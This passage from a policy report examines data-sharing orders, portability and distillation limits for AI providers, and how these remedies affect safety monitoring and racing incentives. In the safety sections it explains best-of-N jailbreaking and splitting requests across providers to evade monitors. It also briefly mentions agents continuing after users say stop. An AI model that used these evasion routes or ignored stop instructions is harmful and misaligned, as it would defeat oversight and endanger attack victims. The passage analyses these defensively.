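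| | Google's search data in the EU | A model provider's customer data |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Search engines and chatbots with search that have at least 50,000 monthly EU users | Model makers with real customers, perhaps excluding the other large providers |
| Data fields | Queries, results, positions, clicks and time spent | Type of task, prompt, output, correction, and whether the customer kept the result |
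| Anonymisation | Must hide who searched | Must also hide what the customer knows |
| Price | Cost of sharing plus a capped return | The same, plus any discounts that the provider gave customers for the data |
| Permitted use | Improving search, but not training general-purpose models | Testing, training specialist models, or training general-purpose models |
| Duration | Up to 5 years, with deletion after 13 months | Perhaps 2 years, because records lose value as models change |

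Who receives the data determines whether the order helps newcomers or the leader's closest rivals, and who could misuse what they learn. The order against Google lets companies of any size above a low minimum receive data. A similar order against Anthropic would send its customers' corrections to OpenAI and Google, which already have large stores of their own. A cap on recipients' size would direct the benefit to newcomers, who need it more.

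Choosing which data fields a model provider must share is difficult. Google must share the data it uses to improve its own search engine. If a similar order covered only the customer data a model provider uses to improve its own models, it would exclude most business content, because providers do not train on that content by default. Rivals would get opt-in data, feedback and usage signals. This limit would respect customers' contracts, but it would also give customers a new reason to refuse training, since agreeing would send their data to several companies instead of one.

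The ban on training general-purpose models causes the greatest difficulty. A search engine can use Google's data without such training, but corrections to a model's work are valuable mainly because they can improve a model. A recipient subject to the ban could still use the records to test its model or to train a specialist tool, such as one for contract review. If the ban were removed, the deletion deadline would be much less effective, because a trained model keeps what it has learned after the recipient deletes the files. The Commission requires recipients to check that models trained on search data do not reproduce it. A model maker would have to do the same for confidential business records, which are longer than search data and more harmful if they leak.

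A cost-based price would suit error logs, but not data that a provider obtained by offering free usage or discounts. The Commission's exception for collection costs that Google cannot recover is a partial solution, although someone would have to check the provider's figures.

### A secret with no name attached

Suppose an engineer at an invented battery company sends this prompt:

> I'm Anna Keller at Nordzell in Kiel. Our cathodes cracked after 400 charges until we added 0.6% niobium and baked them at 815 °C for eleven hours. Write a test plan for the next batch.

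A filter for personal data would delete the first sentence, or at least the name, but the rest would still contain the recipe. A competitor could copy the recipe without knowing who Anna Keller is or where she works.

Hiding the user who wrote the prompt in a group of 1,000 would not protect the cathode recipe, because any reader could still use the temperature and the amount of niobium. Personal data becomes less sensitive when it can't be linked to a person, but a trade secret is valuable because competitors don't know it, so its owner is harmed as soon as one of them reads it. Few companies make such cathodes, so a specialist might also guess whose recipe it is.

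Software cannot reliably find the secret either. A phone number has a recognisable format, but 815 °C looks like any other temperature, and only Nordzell knows that it took two years to find. Even if all numbers were deleted, a competitor would still learn to try niobium. A contract could forbid recipients to use the recipe, but an engineer who has read it cannot forget it. If a recipient trained a model on the prompt, the model might suggest niobium to another battery maker that asked how to stop its cathodes from cracking.

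The Commission's filter for rare words would remove many secrets, but also most long documents. If one word in a thousand is too rare to pass, and rare words occur independently, a four-word search would pass 99.6% of the time and a 3,000-word contract about 5%.

Such a filter would greatly weaken the effect on competition. On the steeper of the two illustrative learning curves, a newcomer makes errors on 15% of tasks and a leader with ten times as much data makes errors on 10%. Receiving 85% of the leader's records would lower the newcomer's error rate to about 10.1%, while receiving 5% would lower it only to about 13.9%. The real gain might be smaller, since the filter would remove the unusual cases that are most useful for training. An order strict enough to protect companies like Nordzell would therefore do little for rivals, unless someone found a much better way to recognise secrets.

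### Sharing statistics instead of records

A provider could instead publish figures about groups of tasks. For example, it might report that customers asked for two million contract reviews in October and had to repeat 12% of those requests, but 31% of the ones about liability caps in shipping contracts. A newcomer could then concentrate on that weakness by hiring shipping lawyers to write examples, without anyone seeing a customer's contract.

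The provider would need rules to stop a figure from exposing one company. It could withhold any figure that covers fewer than 20 customers, or in which one customer accounts for more than a quarter of the requests. Without the second rule, if 50 companies asked about niobium cathodes but Nordzell sent 90% of the requests, a sudden rise would show competitors what Nordzell was working on. National statistics offices use similar rules for figures about businesses.

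These rules would hide many rare tasks, so the statistics would be weakest where newcomers need the most help. The statistics would also omit the corrections, which are the expensive part to replace. But they would cost little, and they would reduce the advantage a provider gets from being the only company that knows where its model fails.

Publication would disadvantage legal-software companies, because every provider would learn that contract review is a large market with many dissatisfied customers, and some might enter it. Detailed, recent figures could also help the few large providers coordinate, which competition authorities try to prevent. Publishing only broad categories after a three-month delay would reduce both problems but make the figures less useful.

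### Pooling data from customers who agree

Under a consent-based pool, a customer would choose which records to contribute, and an independent body would share them with several model makers. Nordzell could contribute its routine paperwork and withhold its recipe. No provider would have to break a confidentiality promise. An order could require a dominant provider to pass on the chosen records promptly and in a usable form.

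If customers contributed 5% of the leader's data, the newcomer in the example would again reach an error rate of about 13.9%. The result might be better than with the strict filter, because customers could agree to share complete, unusual cases that the filter would have deleted, or worse, because the companies with the most valuable knowledge are the least likely to contribute. Every customer benefits from better models whether it contributes or not, so many would leave it to others to share their data. The pool could pay contributors or give them cheaper access to the models it improves.

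The customer's consent is not always enough. A law firm's files, for example, contain its clients' secrets, so the clients would have to agree too. Companies that contribute data also reveal something about competitors that work in similar ways, the problem Acemoglu and colleagues describe. A pool spreads that knowledge to more model makers, which is good for competition between them but means that less of what the companies that refused know stays private.

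For sensitive fields such as law and medicine, the independent body could keep the records and let model makers test their systems on them. A newcomer would submit its model and receive scores for different kinds of tasks, without seeing the files. It would learn less than it would from the records themselves, but hospitals and law firms might accept this arrangement even though they would never release their files for training. The dominant provider should not fill this role. The Commission rejected a proposal to let rivals use search data only on a system hosted by Google, after its own experts had struggled for weeks to get working access to such a system.

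## Would a right to take data elsewhere serve customers better?

Portability is a customer's right to move its own data to another supplier. It lets the customer choose who receives the data, whereas a data-sharing order sends customers' records to companies they did not choose. Nordzell could move its battery research to a second provider without any other model maker seeing the recipe. Nobody would have to anonymise the records, because they would go only to a company Nordzell had decided to trust.

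Portability does much less for newcomers, who get only the records of customers they have already won. Suppose 1% of the leader's customers move to the newcomer in the earlier example, bring their full history and let the newcomer train on all of it. The newcomer started with a tenth of the leader's data, so it would now have 10% more. On the steeper learning curve, its error rate would fall from 15% to about 14.7%. The case for portability therefore depends mainly on what it does for customers who move or could move.

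### The EU's switching rules

The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers of "data processing services" a right to switch. These services provide on-demand access to a shared pool of computing resources that customers can configure and scale. The definition resembles the DMA's cloud category, but the Data Act has no size threshold, and its recitals (the explanatory notes before the articles) expressly include software sold as a service. OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore fall under the Data Act without being gatekeepers.

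Gauci argues in *The EU Data Act and Generative AI* that a model API sold to businesses is hard to exclude from the Act's rules, because the customer is in substance buying computing power. Models rented through Amazon's Bedrock or Microsoft's Azure are even more clearly covered. Consumer chatbots probably fall outside the rules. The European Commission's non-binding *FAQ Data Act* (2026) gives the comparable example of a music streaming service, whose customers want music rather than computing resources. Business versions of chatbots come closer to being covered if the customer can manage workspaces, set retention periods and deploy its own fine-tuned models. Specialist legal tools have to be assessed product by product.

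A provider could reply that its API customers also want answers, just as listeners want music. That reply is weaker if the provider charges by the amount of text processed, but no court seems to have settled the point.

The provider of a covered service can require a departing law firm to give at most two months' notice. The provider then has 30 days to complete the move, and must keep the service running and give reasonable help during that time. The firm has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data before the provider erases it. The whole process should take about four months. If 30 days is technically unfeasible for the move, the provider must explain why and may take up to seven months. The firm can also extend the moving period once for its own convenience.

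From 12 January 2027 the provider may not charge customers for switching. Until then it may recover only its direct costs. The ban covers fees for transferring data out (Nordqvist, 2026, *EU cloud switching fees end in January*), but the customer must still pay ordinary service fees and its own migration costs. A customer that uses two providers side by side may also have to pay the cost of moving data between them.

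Transfer fees were never the main obstacle to moving text. The legal-software company makes two million requests a month, which might produce 200 gigabytes of text at 100 kilobytes per request. Exporting that text would cost $18 at an assumed nine cents per gigabyte.

The exceptions matter more. A provider may withhold data about the internal functioning of its service where export would risk exposing its trade secrets, as long as withholding the data does not impede or delay the switch. It could plausibly withhold its safety classifiers' scores or its rules for choosing which model handles a request. The reasoning that some models produce before they answer is a harder case. OpenAI bills customers for this reasoning as output but shows them at most a summary, so a customer could argue that it is output data and OpenAI could argue that it is a trade secret.

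Test versions offered for a limited time are exempt from all the switching duties. AI companies release many features as previews, so a firm that stores its agents' memory in a preview feature may have no right to export that memory.

### What the digital omnibus would change

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Data Act as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of changes to several data laws. The proposal would exempt contracts signed by 12 September 2025 from most of the switching duties if the provider has largely adapted the service to a single customer or is small or medium-sized. Neither exemption covers basic infrastructure, and the ban on switching charges would still apply.

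These exemptions would hardly affect the leading model providers, which are too large for one of them and mostly sell standard products. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* describes a more important change in the Council's compromise text, which would expressly allow proportionate penalties for leaving a fixed-term contract early. Only a recital mentions such penalties now. The text would also leave open whether customers can end such a contract early or can only move their data. A firm that has committed to spend $5 million over three years gains little from exporting its data for free if it must keep paying.

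None of this is law yet. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to agree its own in February. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026), draft opinions from two parliamentary committees would delete the new exemptions, partly because providers might relabel standard products as custom-made. The industry group DIGITALEUROPE (2026) wants to exclude all platform and software services from the switching duties, which would probably exempt most access to AI models.

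### What a business needs to take with it

Under the Data Act, a customer must be able to export at least its input and output data, including metadata that its use of the service helped to generate. Gauci thinks this gives no access to "model outputs as such", citing a recital that excludes information derived by proprietary algorithms. But that recital concerns data from connected products such as cars, and the recital on switching explicitly mentions output data. The table follows the recital on switching.

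| What the business needs | Does the Data Act cover it? | Would it work with another model? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and standing instructions | Yes | Yes, after testing and some rewriting |
| Logs of requests and answers | Yes, if the provider still holds them | Yes, as records or test material |
| Corrections and ratings | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning data | Yes | Yes, though contracts may restrict training on the old model's answers |
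| Stored agent memory | Probably | Written notes would, but other formats may not |
| Evaluation sets and past scores | Yes, if stored with the provider | Yes |
| Tool connections | The customer's settings, but not the provider's own software | Partly, and the customer must grant access again |
| Search index of the customer's files | The files, but perhaps not the index | The customer usually has to rebuild the index |
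| Fine-tuned weights | Probably not | Only with the same base model |
| What the provider has learned | No | There is nothing to move |

A company that uses the API can save its prompts and answers as its own software sends and receives them. A right to export matters more in the providers' apps, where chats, files and memory build up on the providers' servers. The right covers only data the provider still holds, so a firm with zero data retention would have only the copies it kept itself.

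Agent memory might include notes such as "this client never accepts uncapped liability", which any model can read. A search index, by contrast, represents each passage as a list of numbers computed by a particular model, and another model would compute different numbers for the same passage. Tool connections have become easier to move since OpenAI and Google adopted the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024.

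Evaluation sets may be the most useful item, because a firm can use them to check whether a new model does its work as well as the old one. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns of "a small number of AI systems"*, Nadella considers a company independent if it can replace the base model without losing the knowledge it has built on top. A company with good tests and clean records would come close to meeting that standard, but one that relies on a fine-tuned model would find it harder.

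### Fine-tuned models and absorbed knowledge

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a customer's examples. One common method leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small adapter. If W is one of the model's tables of parameters, the fine-tuned model uses

W + BA,

where B and A are much smaller tables. If W has 8,192 rows and columns, it holds about 67 million numbers. With an inner dimension of 16, B and A together hold about 262,000. The provider could hand over B and A without revealing much about its model, but they are adjustments to W and would be useless without it. Handing over W as well would give away the provider's main asset.

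The Data Act probably requires neither. It covers "digital assets" only if the customer may use them independently of its contract with the provider, and a fine-tuned version of Claude or GPT runs only on a service that offers that model. Providers also need not transfer assets that are trade secrets or protected by intellectual property rights. The duty to erase a departing customer's data also uses the term "digital assets", so on this reading it may not clearly cover the adapter either. Customers should ask for a contract term that requires the provider to delete the adapter.

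A more practical right would cover all the examples, training settings and test results needed to repeat the fine-tuning elsewhere. The Data Act already covers the examples, which are often the expensive part because lawyers or engineers had to write and check them. The new model may learn different things from the same examples, so the customer would still have to test it.

Exporting a customer's data does not remove what the provider has already learned from that customer's corrections or failed requests. The legal-software company could leave with a complete copy of its data and still have to compete with a contract-review tool that its former supplier designed with that knowledge.

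### How much easier would switching become?

Suppose switching costs a customer S, and it expects to use the new model for T months. Its present provider can charge up to

S / T

more per month than an equally good rival before it pays the customer to leave. If the legal-software company faces switching costs of $1.2 million and plans two years ahead, that margin is $50,000 a month. Suppose $300,000 of the cost comes from extracting and converting data, and the rest from rewriting prompts, testing and retraining staff. A perfect right to portability would reduce the margin to $37,500. The gain is worthwhile, but three-quarters of the lock-in remains. This fits the model by Xu and colleagues, in which customers become dependent through their own experience with a provider's model.

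Portability helps most where a product has adapted to an individual customer, which Hagiu and Wright identified as a source of switching costs. A new provider that receives two years of a firm's corrections can start from them. Customers who stay may also benefit, because their provider knows they could leave. In 1993, American regulators let businesses keep their toll-free numbers when changing phone companies, and the economist Brian Viard found that AT&T then lowered its prices for toll-free service. But prompts, unlike phone numbers, can work differently with a new provider's model. Easier switching may also end some introductory discounts, since providers would have less reason to offer them to customers they cannot expect to keep.

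Earlier portability schemes had mixed results. A 2018 EU regulation encouraged cloud companies to write voluntary codes for moving data, and the Data Act's recitals cite the codes' limited uptake as a reason for binding rules. The DMA's portability tools have been used only modestly so far. Britain's open banking did much better, with more than 15 million users by 2025. The competition authority had ordered the nine largest banks to build standard interfaces and pay for a body to maintain them. But most people use open banking for payments and budgeting apps, not to change banks.

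A common format for agent memory and correction records would probably help AI customers more than a longer list of exportable data. The Data Act allows the Commission to set common technical specifications for software services. Where none exist, a provider need only export the data in a structured, commonly used, machine-readable form, and the new provider must work out how to interpret it. The Act's stronger duty to help customers achieve equivalent functionality after a switch applies only to basic infrastructure.

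### May customers train on the answers they pay for?

A customer with a right to export a model's answers could still be limited in how it uses them, because the leading providers' contracts restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models. In his July essay, Nadella calls this a double standard. According to The Next Web, he objects that AI companies claim fair use, an exception in American copyright law, when they train on the public web, but stop customers from training on what the models produce. On this view, a firm that has paid for an answer should be free to learn from it, as a junior lawyer learns from an outside expert's memo.

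Microsoft would benefit from such a freedom, since its own models lag behind the leaders, as The Decoder notes. The legal comparison is also imperfect, because fair use is a defence to a copyright claim, while the limits on outputs are contract terms that the customer accepted. But many websites' terms also forbid automated copying, so the providers' position still looks inconsistent.

Model providers' best argument against distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is that it lets others copy an expensive investment cheaply. In 2023 researchers at Stanford trained a small chatbot, Alpaca, on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model, for less than $600. Later that year a Berkeley team found that such imitations copied a model's style much better than its knowledge, which suggested that the threat was limited. Distillation has since improved. In January 2025 the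 Chinese company DeepSeek showed that training on about 800,000 samples, most of them generated by its R1 model, made much smaller models far better at mathematics. If competitors can acquire a large part of a new model's ability this way, its developer has less time to recover the cost of the research and failed experiments behind it.

Providers also argue that a copy loses their safeguards. A model trained only on useful answers may never learn which requests the original would have refused. The provider's classifiers, account checks and monitoring run outside the model, so they do not transfer. This is a serious concern for a general-purpose copy with strong skills in biology or hacking, but a weak reason to stop a law firm from training a small model to sort contract clauses.

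A limit on volume would not separate ordinary customers from those copying the model, since the legal-software company receives more answers in a day than were needed to train Alpaca. A rule based on purpose seems better. Customers could train specialist tools on answers from their own work, but could not use those answers to build a general-purpose model or pass them to someone who would. The rule would be hard to enforce because a provider cannot see what happens to answers after they leave its systems. The provider would also have to accept some lost sales, since a specialist tool may replace many calls to the original model.

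If the legal-software company moves from Claude to GPT and fine-tunes its new model on two years of corrected contracts, many of the examples will contain text that Claude wrote. OpenAI could confine the training to a separate adapter for that customer, which would do little harm to Anthropic's investment. The Data Act requires providers to remove contractual obstacles to moving exportable data, so the company could argue that Anthropic may not enforce a ban on training with this text. Anthropic would reply that its terms restrict training on the data, not moving it, and that the company can still keep the old answers as records or use them as tests.

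## How would these remedies change the incentive to build safely?

Providers search customer data to detect misuse and to improve their products. A provider that keeps less data holds fewer trade secrets but may miss more attacks. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI took opposite positions on this trade-off, then moved closer together within weeks.

### The retention dispute of 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is open to the public, while only approved partners can use Mythos 5. *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* requires Anthropic to keep every prompt and answer from these models for 30 days, even for organisations that otherwise have zero data retention. Nothing changed for consumers, whose data Anthropic already kept. Employees can read a business conversation only if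 software flags it for potential serious harm or the customer asks them to, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

Some customers objected at once. Microsoft in effect restricted employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers reviewed the rule, according to reports cited in CX Today's *Fable 5's Double Exposure*. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* raised the concern that governments might be able to see the stored data. Anthropic's August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, had called the rule essential but predicted "real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)".

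OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August it promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep offering zero retention. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for misuse across requests without showing the text to OpenAI's staff. The next day Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to let business customers store the required records themselves. Popular AI's *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (2026) pointed out that a copy would still be mandatory under this plan, though stored elsewhere.

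Anthropic announced the new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including large American banks. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026) described the change as a retreat under pressure from customers.

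*Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 23 November that Anthropic's business customers could now keep prompts and answers on their own servers. Anthropic is rolling this out gradually, starting with a first group of customers, according to *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (Europa Press, 2026). The default is still 30 days' retention. Eligible customers also still have a temporary zero-retention option for internal use of Fable, but not Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Anthropic may withdraw this option. OpenAI was testing its own system with early customers in August and planned a wider rollout from September.

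### Misuse that shows only across many requests

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks a model about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Each question could come from a system administrator, but together they may point to a planned break-in.

Attackers also use repetition. In best-of-N jailbreaking, they send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt that the model should refuse, hoping that one will work. If each version succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N versions succeeds is

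1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is 0.5%, an attacker who sends 500 versions succeeds about 92% of the time. A filter that checks each request separately has 500 chances to fail, whereas software that compares requests could block the account after the first twenty.

A thief who has stolen a bank's login may never send a forbidden request, so the main clue is that the traffic no longer resembles the bank's usual work. Agents can also go wrong during a task, for example by continuing after the user has told them to stop.

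A provider could catch some of this with usage signals alone. For example, it could find the attacker who sent 500 variations by counting refused requests. But that count would miss a campaign in which the model refused none of the steps, so the software needs at least temporary access to the text.

### Checking text that the provider does not hold

| | Anthropic's June rule | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
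|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | With Anthropic or the cloud company | With the customer, or with OpenAI under the customer's encryption keys | In the customer's own cloud account, if it chooses |
| Who reviews flagged text | A small group of Anthropic employees | The customer | The customer |
| What the provider's staff learn | The flagged conversation | The type and severity of the activity | No review by Anthropic's staff is required |

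Suppose a thief uses a bank's stolen login to search for flaws in other companies' systems. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the requests go into the bank's own storage. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of them and alerts the bank's security team, which can read the requests and cancel the login. Under Private Safety Processing, the bank would get a similar alert, and OpenAI would also receive a short label, which it could use to decide whether to suspend the account.

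Both designs work better when the customer is the victim than when it is the attacker, because an attacker can ignore the alert or explain it away. OpenAI can still act on the label, but its staff cannot read the conversation to check whether the label is wrong. A legitimate security company that OpenAI suspended by mistake would have to share its records to clear itself. Anthropic still runs its real-time filters and enforcement systems on all traffic, so it does not depend entirely on customers to police themselves.

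Software must have access to readable text at some point to look for attacks in it, and neither company's announcement explains in detail how the company keeps that text from its own staff. Separate stores may also make it harder to find an attacker who spreads requests across several customers' accounts, depending on what information the software can transfer between stores.

### Did competition improve the safeguard or weaken it?

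There is a good case that competition improved Anthropic's rule. Customers under zero retention had no monitoring across requests before June. A bank that could not legally accept the first rule can accept the September version, so monitoring may now reach traffic it would otherwise have missed. The bank also no longer has to trust Anthropic with a month of its prompts. Customers would have had less power to insist on these changes without other suppliers.

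The temporary exemption is the best evidence for the opposite view. Anthropic had called 30-day retention essential, yet in September it suspended the rule for eligible customers before the replacement was ready. For almost twelve weeks, until the first customers got the new system, those companies could use Anthropic's strongest public model with only real-time checks. The exemption covered internal business applications, which are probably less risky than anonymous accounts, but Anthropic had cited the theft of business customers' logins as a reason for monitoring.

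It is less clear that OpenAI's announcement caused the change. Anthropic could hardly have consulted more than 100 customers and three cloud companies in the thirteen days between the two announcements, so it must have started earlier. Customers' reluctance to use Fable 5 probably mattered more, although OpenAI may have sped up Anthropic's announcement and the temporary exemption.

A test of the safeguards would provide better evidence than the chronology. Outside experts could run 200 simulated attack campaigns through accounts under each design and compare how many the software detected, how quickly, and with how many false alarms. If the software caught 185 campaigns under central retention and 180 under customer-held storage, competition would have delivered almost the same protection with much less exposure of customers' secrets. If it caught only 120 under customer-held storage, customers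 would have gained confidentiality but the attackers' victims would have been less protected. Figures on how often human reviewers found something the software had missed, and on misuse rates among the exempted customers, would also help. Neither company appears to have published them.

A competition remedy could easily interfere with safety monitoring. For example, a law that required consent for every use of customer data would let an attacker opt out of monitoring. A data silo can separate uses by purpose, so that the safety team may search the records but the team that builds the provider's product for lawyers may not see them. The silo should also keep the safety team's summaries of those records from the product team.

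### The racing argument

The retention dispute concerned one safeguard. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled the more general risk that competing developers will cut back on safety to finish first.

In their model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest

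c − s

wins, so caution costs speed. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, which leaves every team with nothing. A team that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and a team that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − e. The letter e stands for enmity. If it is 0, teams do not care who wins, and if it is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by a margin Δ. If the second team chooses safety s₂, the leader can afford s₂ + Δ and still just win. The second team gains by cutting its safety further as long as

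s₂ > (1 − e)(s₂ + Δ),

which means that it would rather win with its own risky AI than lose to the leader's safer one. The cutting stops when the two sides are equal. The leader's safety is then Δ/e, or 1 if that figure is higher. With a margin of 0.4 and enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses safety of 0.5 and has an even chance of causing a disaster. If the margin falls to 0.2, the chance rises to 75%.

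Adding teams usually makes the race closer. The next table works out the model's average risk when enmity and μ are both 1.

| Number of teams | Chance of disaster if teams know no one's capability, including their own | Chance of disaster if they know everyone's |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 6 | 83% | 86% |

Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know their positions. A team that knows nothing about its position chooses a level of safety that suits the average race. A leader that knows a rival is close cuts safety much further, and this outweighs the extra caution of a leader that knows it is far ahead. The effect of adding teams varies. It can reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because weak teams take the biggest risks and seldom win when there are more competitors.

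These percentages are not forecasts for Anthropic or OpenAI. The model has one race with a permanent winner, whereas in practice a provider that loses one round can win the next. It also leaves out customers, courts and regulators, and assumes that safety brings a team no commercial benefit and always slows it down. The model is still useful for working out which competition remedies might make a race more dangerous, and why.

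### Would sharing customer data make the race closer?

In March 2026 Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, counted "at least five frontier AI labs", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). In the table, most of the extra risk comes from going from two teams to five, and a sixth adds only about three percentage points. Customer data would probably not create a sixth frontier lab anyway, because a newcomer with the leader's corrections might build an excellent contract-review tool but would still lack the computing power and capital to train a frontier model.

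The greater concern is that an order could shrink the leader's margin by giving the data to its largest rivals, which are already close behind. On the illustrative learning curves used earlier, Anthropic's larger store of data would make its reducible error 6 to 16% lower than OpenAI's, and sharing would remove that difference. The effect may be small compared with differences in computing power and research, but it would increase the danger by narrowing the lead. A cap on recipients' size, which already makes sense as a way to help newcomers, would avoid most of this problem.

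Rivals might also use shared statistics about failed tasks to work out how far ahead the leader is. Public benchmarks and frequent releases already reveal much of this, so the added risk seems small.

Remedies can also make a race safer by letting customers take their data elsewhere and by stopping the winner from using customers' secrets to take over their markets. A provider then loses less by coming second, which lowers enmity in the model. If a remedy halves both the leader's margin, from 0.4 to 0.2, and enmity, from 0.8 to 0.4, the leader's safety stays at 0.5. Remedies lower enmity only if the companies are racing for lasting market power. A company that races because it thinks a rival would misuse advanced AI will not slow down just because its customers have gained a right to export their chats.

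The racing argument is therefore mainly an objection to giving one frontier lab's data to another. It is a weak objection to a data silo, which leaves the gap between the leading models almost unchanged, and to portability, which moves only the records of customers who choose to leave.

### Customers who can leave

The model leaves out customers, which is a serious omission because a provider that sells unsafe products can lose business. Suppose a safety measure costs $20 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a serious incident from 10% to 5%. If an incident would drive away customers worth $1 billion in profit, the measure saves $50 million a year on average, so the provider should adopt it. If most customers are locked in and only $200 million would leave, the measure saves $10 million, which is less than it costs. Portability makes it easier for customers to leave, so it can make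 safety measures like this one profitable.

Customers must be able to tell which provider is safer, though, and they mainly care about harm to themselves. A bank would leave a provider whose agent deleted its records, but it has much less reason to leave because a stranger used the same model to attack a hospital. In the retention dispute, customers used their bargaining power to demand confidentiality. Anthropic reports that they generally understood the security value of retention, and some banks wanted help monitoring their own agents, which protects the banks too. Nothing suggests that many customers would have paid extra to protect outsiders.

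Competition also does not always stop a provider from slowing down alone. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training work to deal with safety concerns, while Anthropic saw no current need to do the same, according to Axios. This shows that a leading company can pause briefly, but it gives little evidence about whether one could pause for long.

### More copies, more targets

Suppose one provider holds the records of 1,000 customers and has a 1% chance of a serious breach each year. An order then sends copies to five other companies, each with a 2% chance. If breaches are independent, the chance of at least one is

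1 − 0.99 × 0.98⁵,

or about 10.5%, and any of these breaches could expose all 1,000 customers. If each customer instead held only its own records and had a 2% chance of a breach, about 20 customers would suffer one in an average year. That is more than the average of ten under central storage, but no single breach would expose everyone.

Customer-held storage thus replaces the risk of a rare disaster with more frequent small losses. It also avoids giving another company access to the data. Customers told Anthropic that adding another "trusted data vendor" requires them to notify their own clients, change contracts and meet internal storage and audit requirements. Under a data-sharing order, every recipient would be such a vendor. Audits like those required of companies that receive Google's search data would reduce the risk, but the expense would burden small recipients most.

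Portability creates a different weakness, because a thief with a stolen login could use the export tool to take a law firm's entire history at once. A second approval for large exports would help. A waiting period would help more, but it conflicts with the DMA's requirement that gatekeepers provide data in real time.

Easy switching can also help attackers hide. Someone planning a break-in could ask Claude the first question and GPT the next, so that neither provider would see both. To catch this, the providers would have to share information about suspicious accounts.

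### When rivals cooperate on safety

Agreements between competitors can violate competition law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU contains a similar ban. Unlike the rules on dominance, both can apply to companies without great market power.

Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield analysed the conflict, mainly under EU law, in *AI & Antitrust* (2021). They support cooperation on safety but warn that some forms of it could break Article 101. Article 101 permits a restrictive agreement if it brings benefits such as technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. Companies that jointly publish safety research should pass this test fairly easily. A harder case is OpenAI's promise, in its 2018 charter, to stop competing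 with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to assist it instead. If the two leading developers did this, they would no longer compete with each other.

American law is less receptive to safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price, arguing that low bids led to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was harmful. Rivals may still set technical standards or test products together if the benefits to competition outweigh the harm. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter plainly useful joint testing and information sharing.

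Anthropic feared losing customers over its retention rule if competitors did not adopt a similar one. An agreement with OpenAI to require 30 days' retention would have removed that fear, but the two companies would have jointly denied customers a contract term they valued. The companies would also have had less reason to develop designs that leave the data with the customer.

### The Buist lawsuit

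Four people who pay for AI subscriptions have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the Sherman Act over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together and put more effort into safety. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to the complaint described in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", but Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the work could begin without one. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind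 for several weeks.

The subscribers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in California on 18 September, on behalf of paying users across the country. They argue that customers get less for their money when companies agree to improve products more slowly than they would if they competed. They want an injunction and triple damages. They do not object to each company slowing down on its own, or to the companies asking Congress for an exemption. They treat the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway.

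The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, but executives who publicly support the same idea have not necessarily agreed to act on it. The confirmation that three companies had been working together is stronger evidence, but the companies may have been designing safety tests, which would be easier to defend than delaying products. Damages would also be hard to prove. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, two months after the essay, so subscribers would have to show that it would otherwise have come sooner or been better. The court does not appear to have ruled on the claim yet.

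### Should Congress create an exemption?

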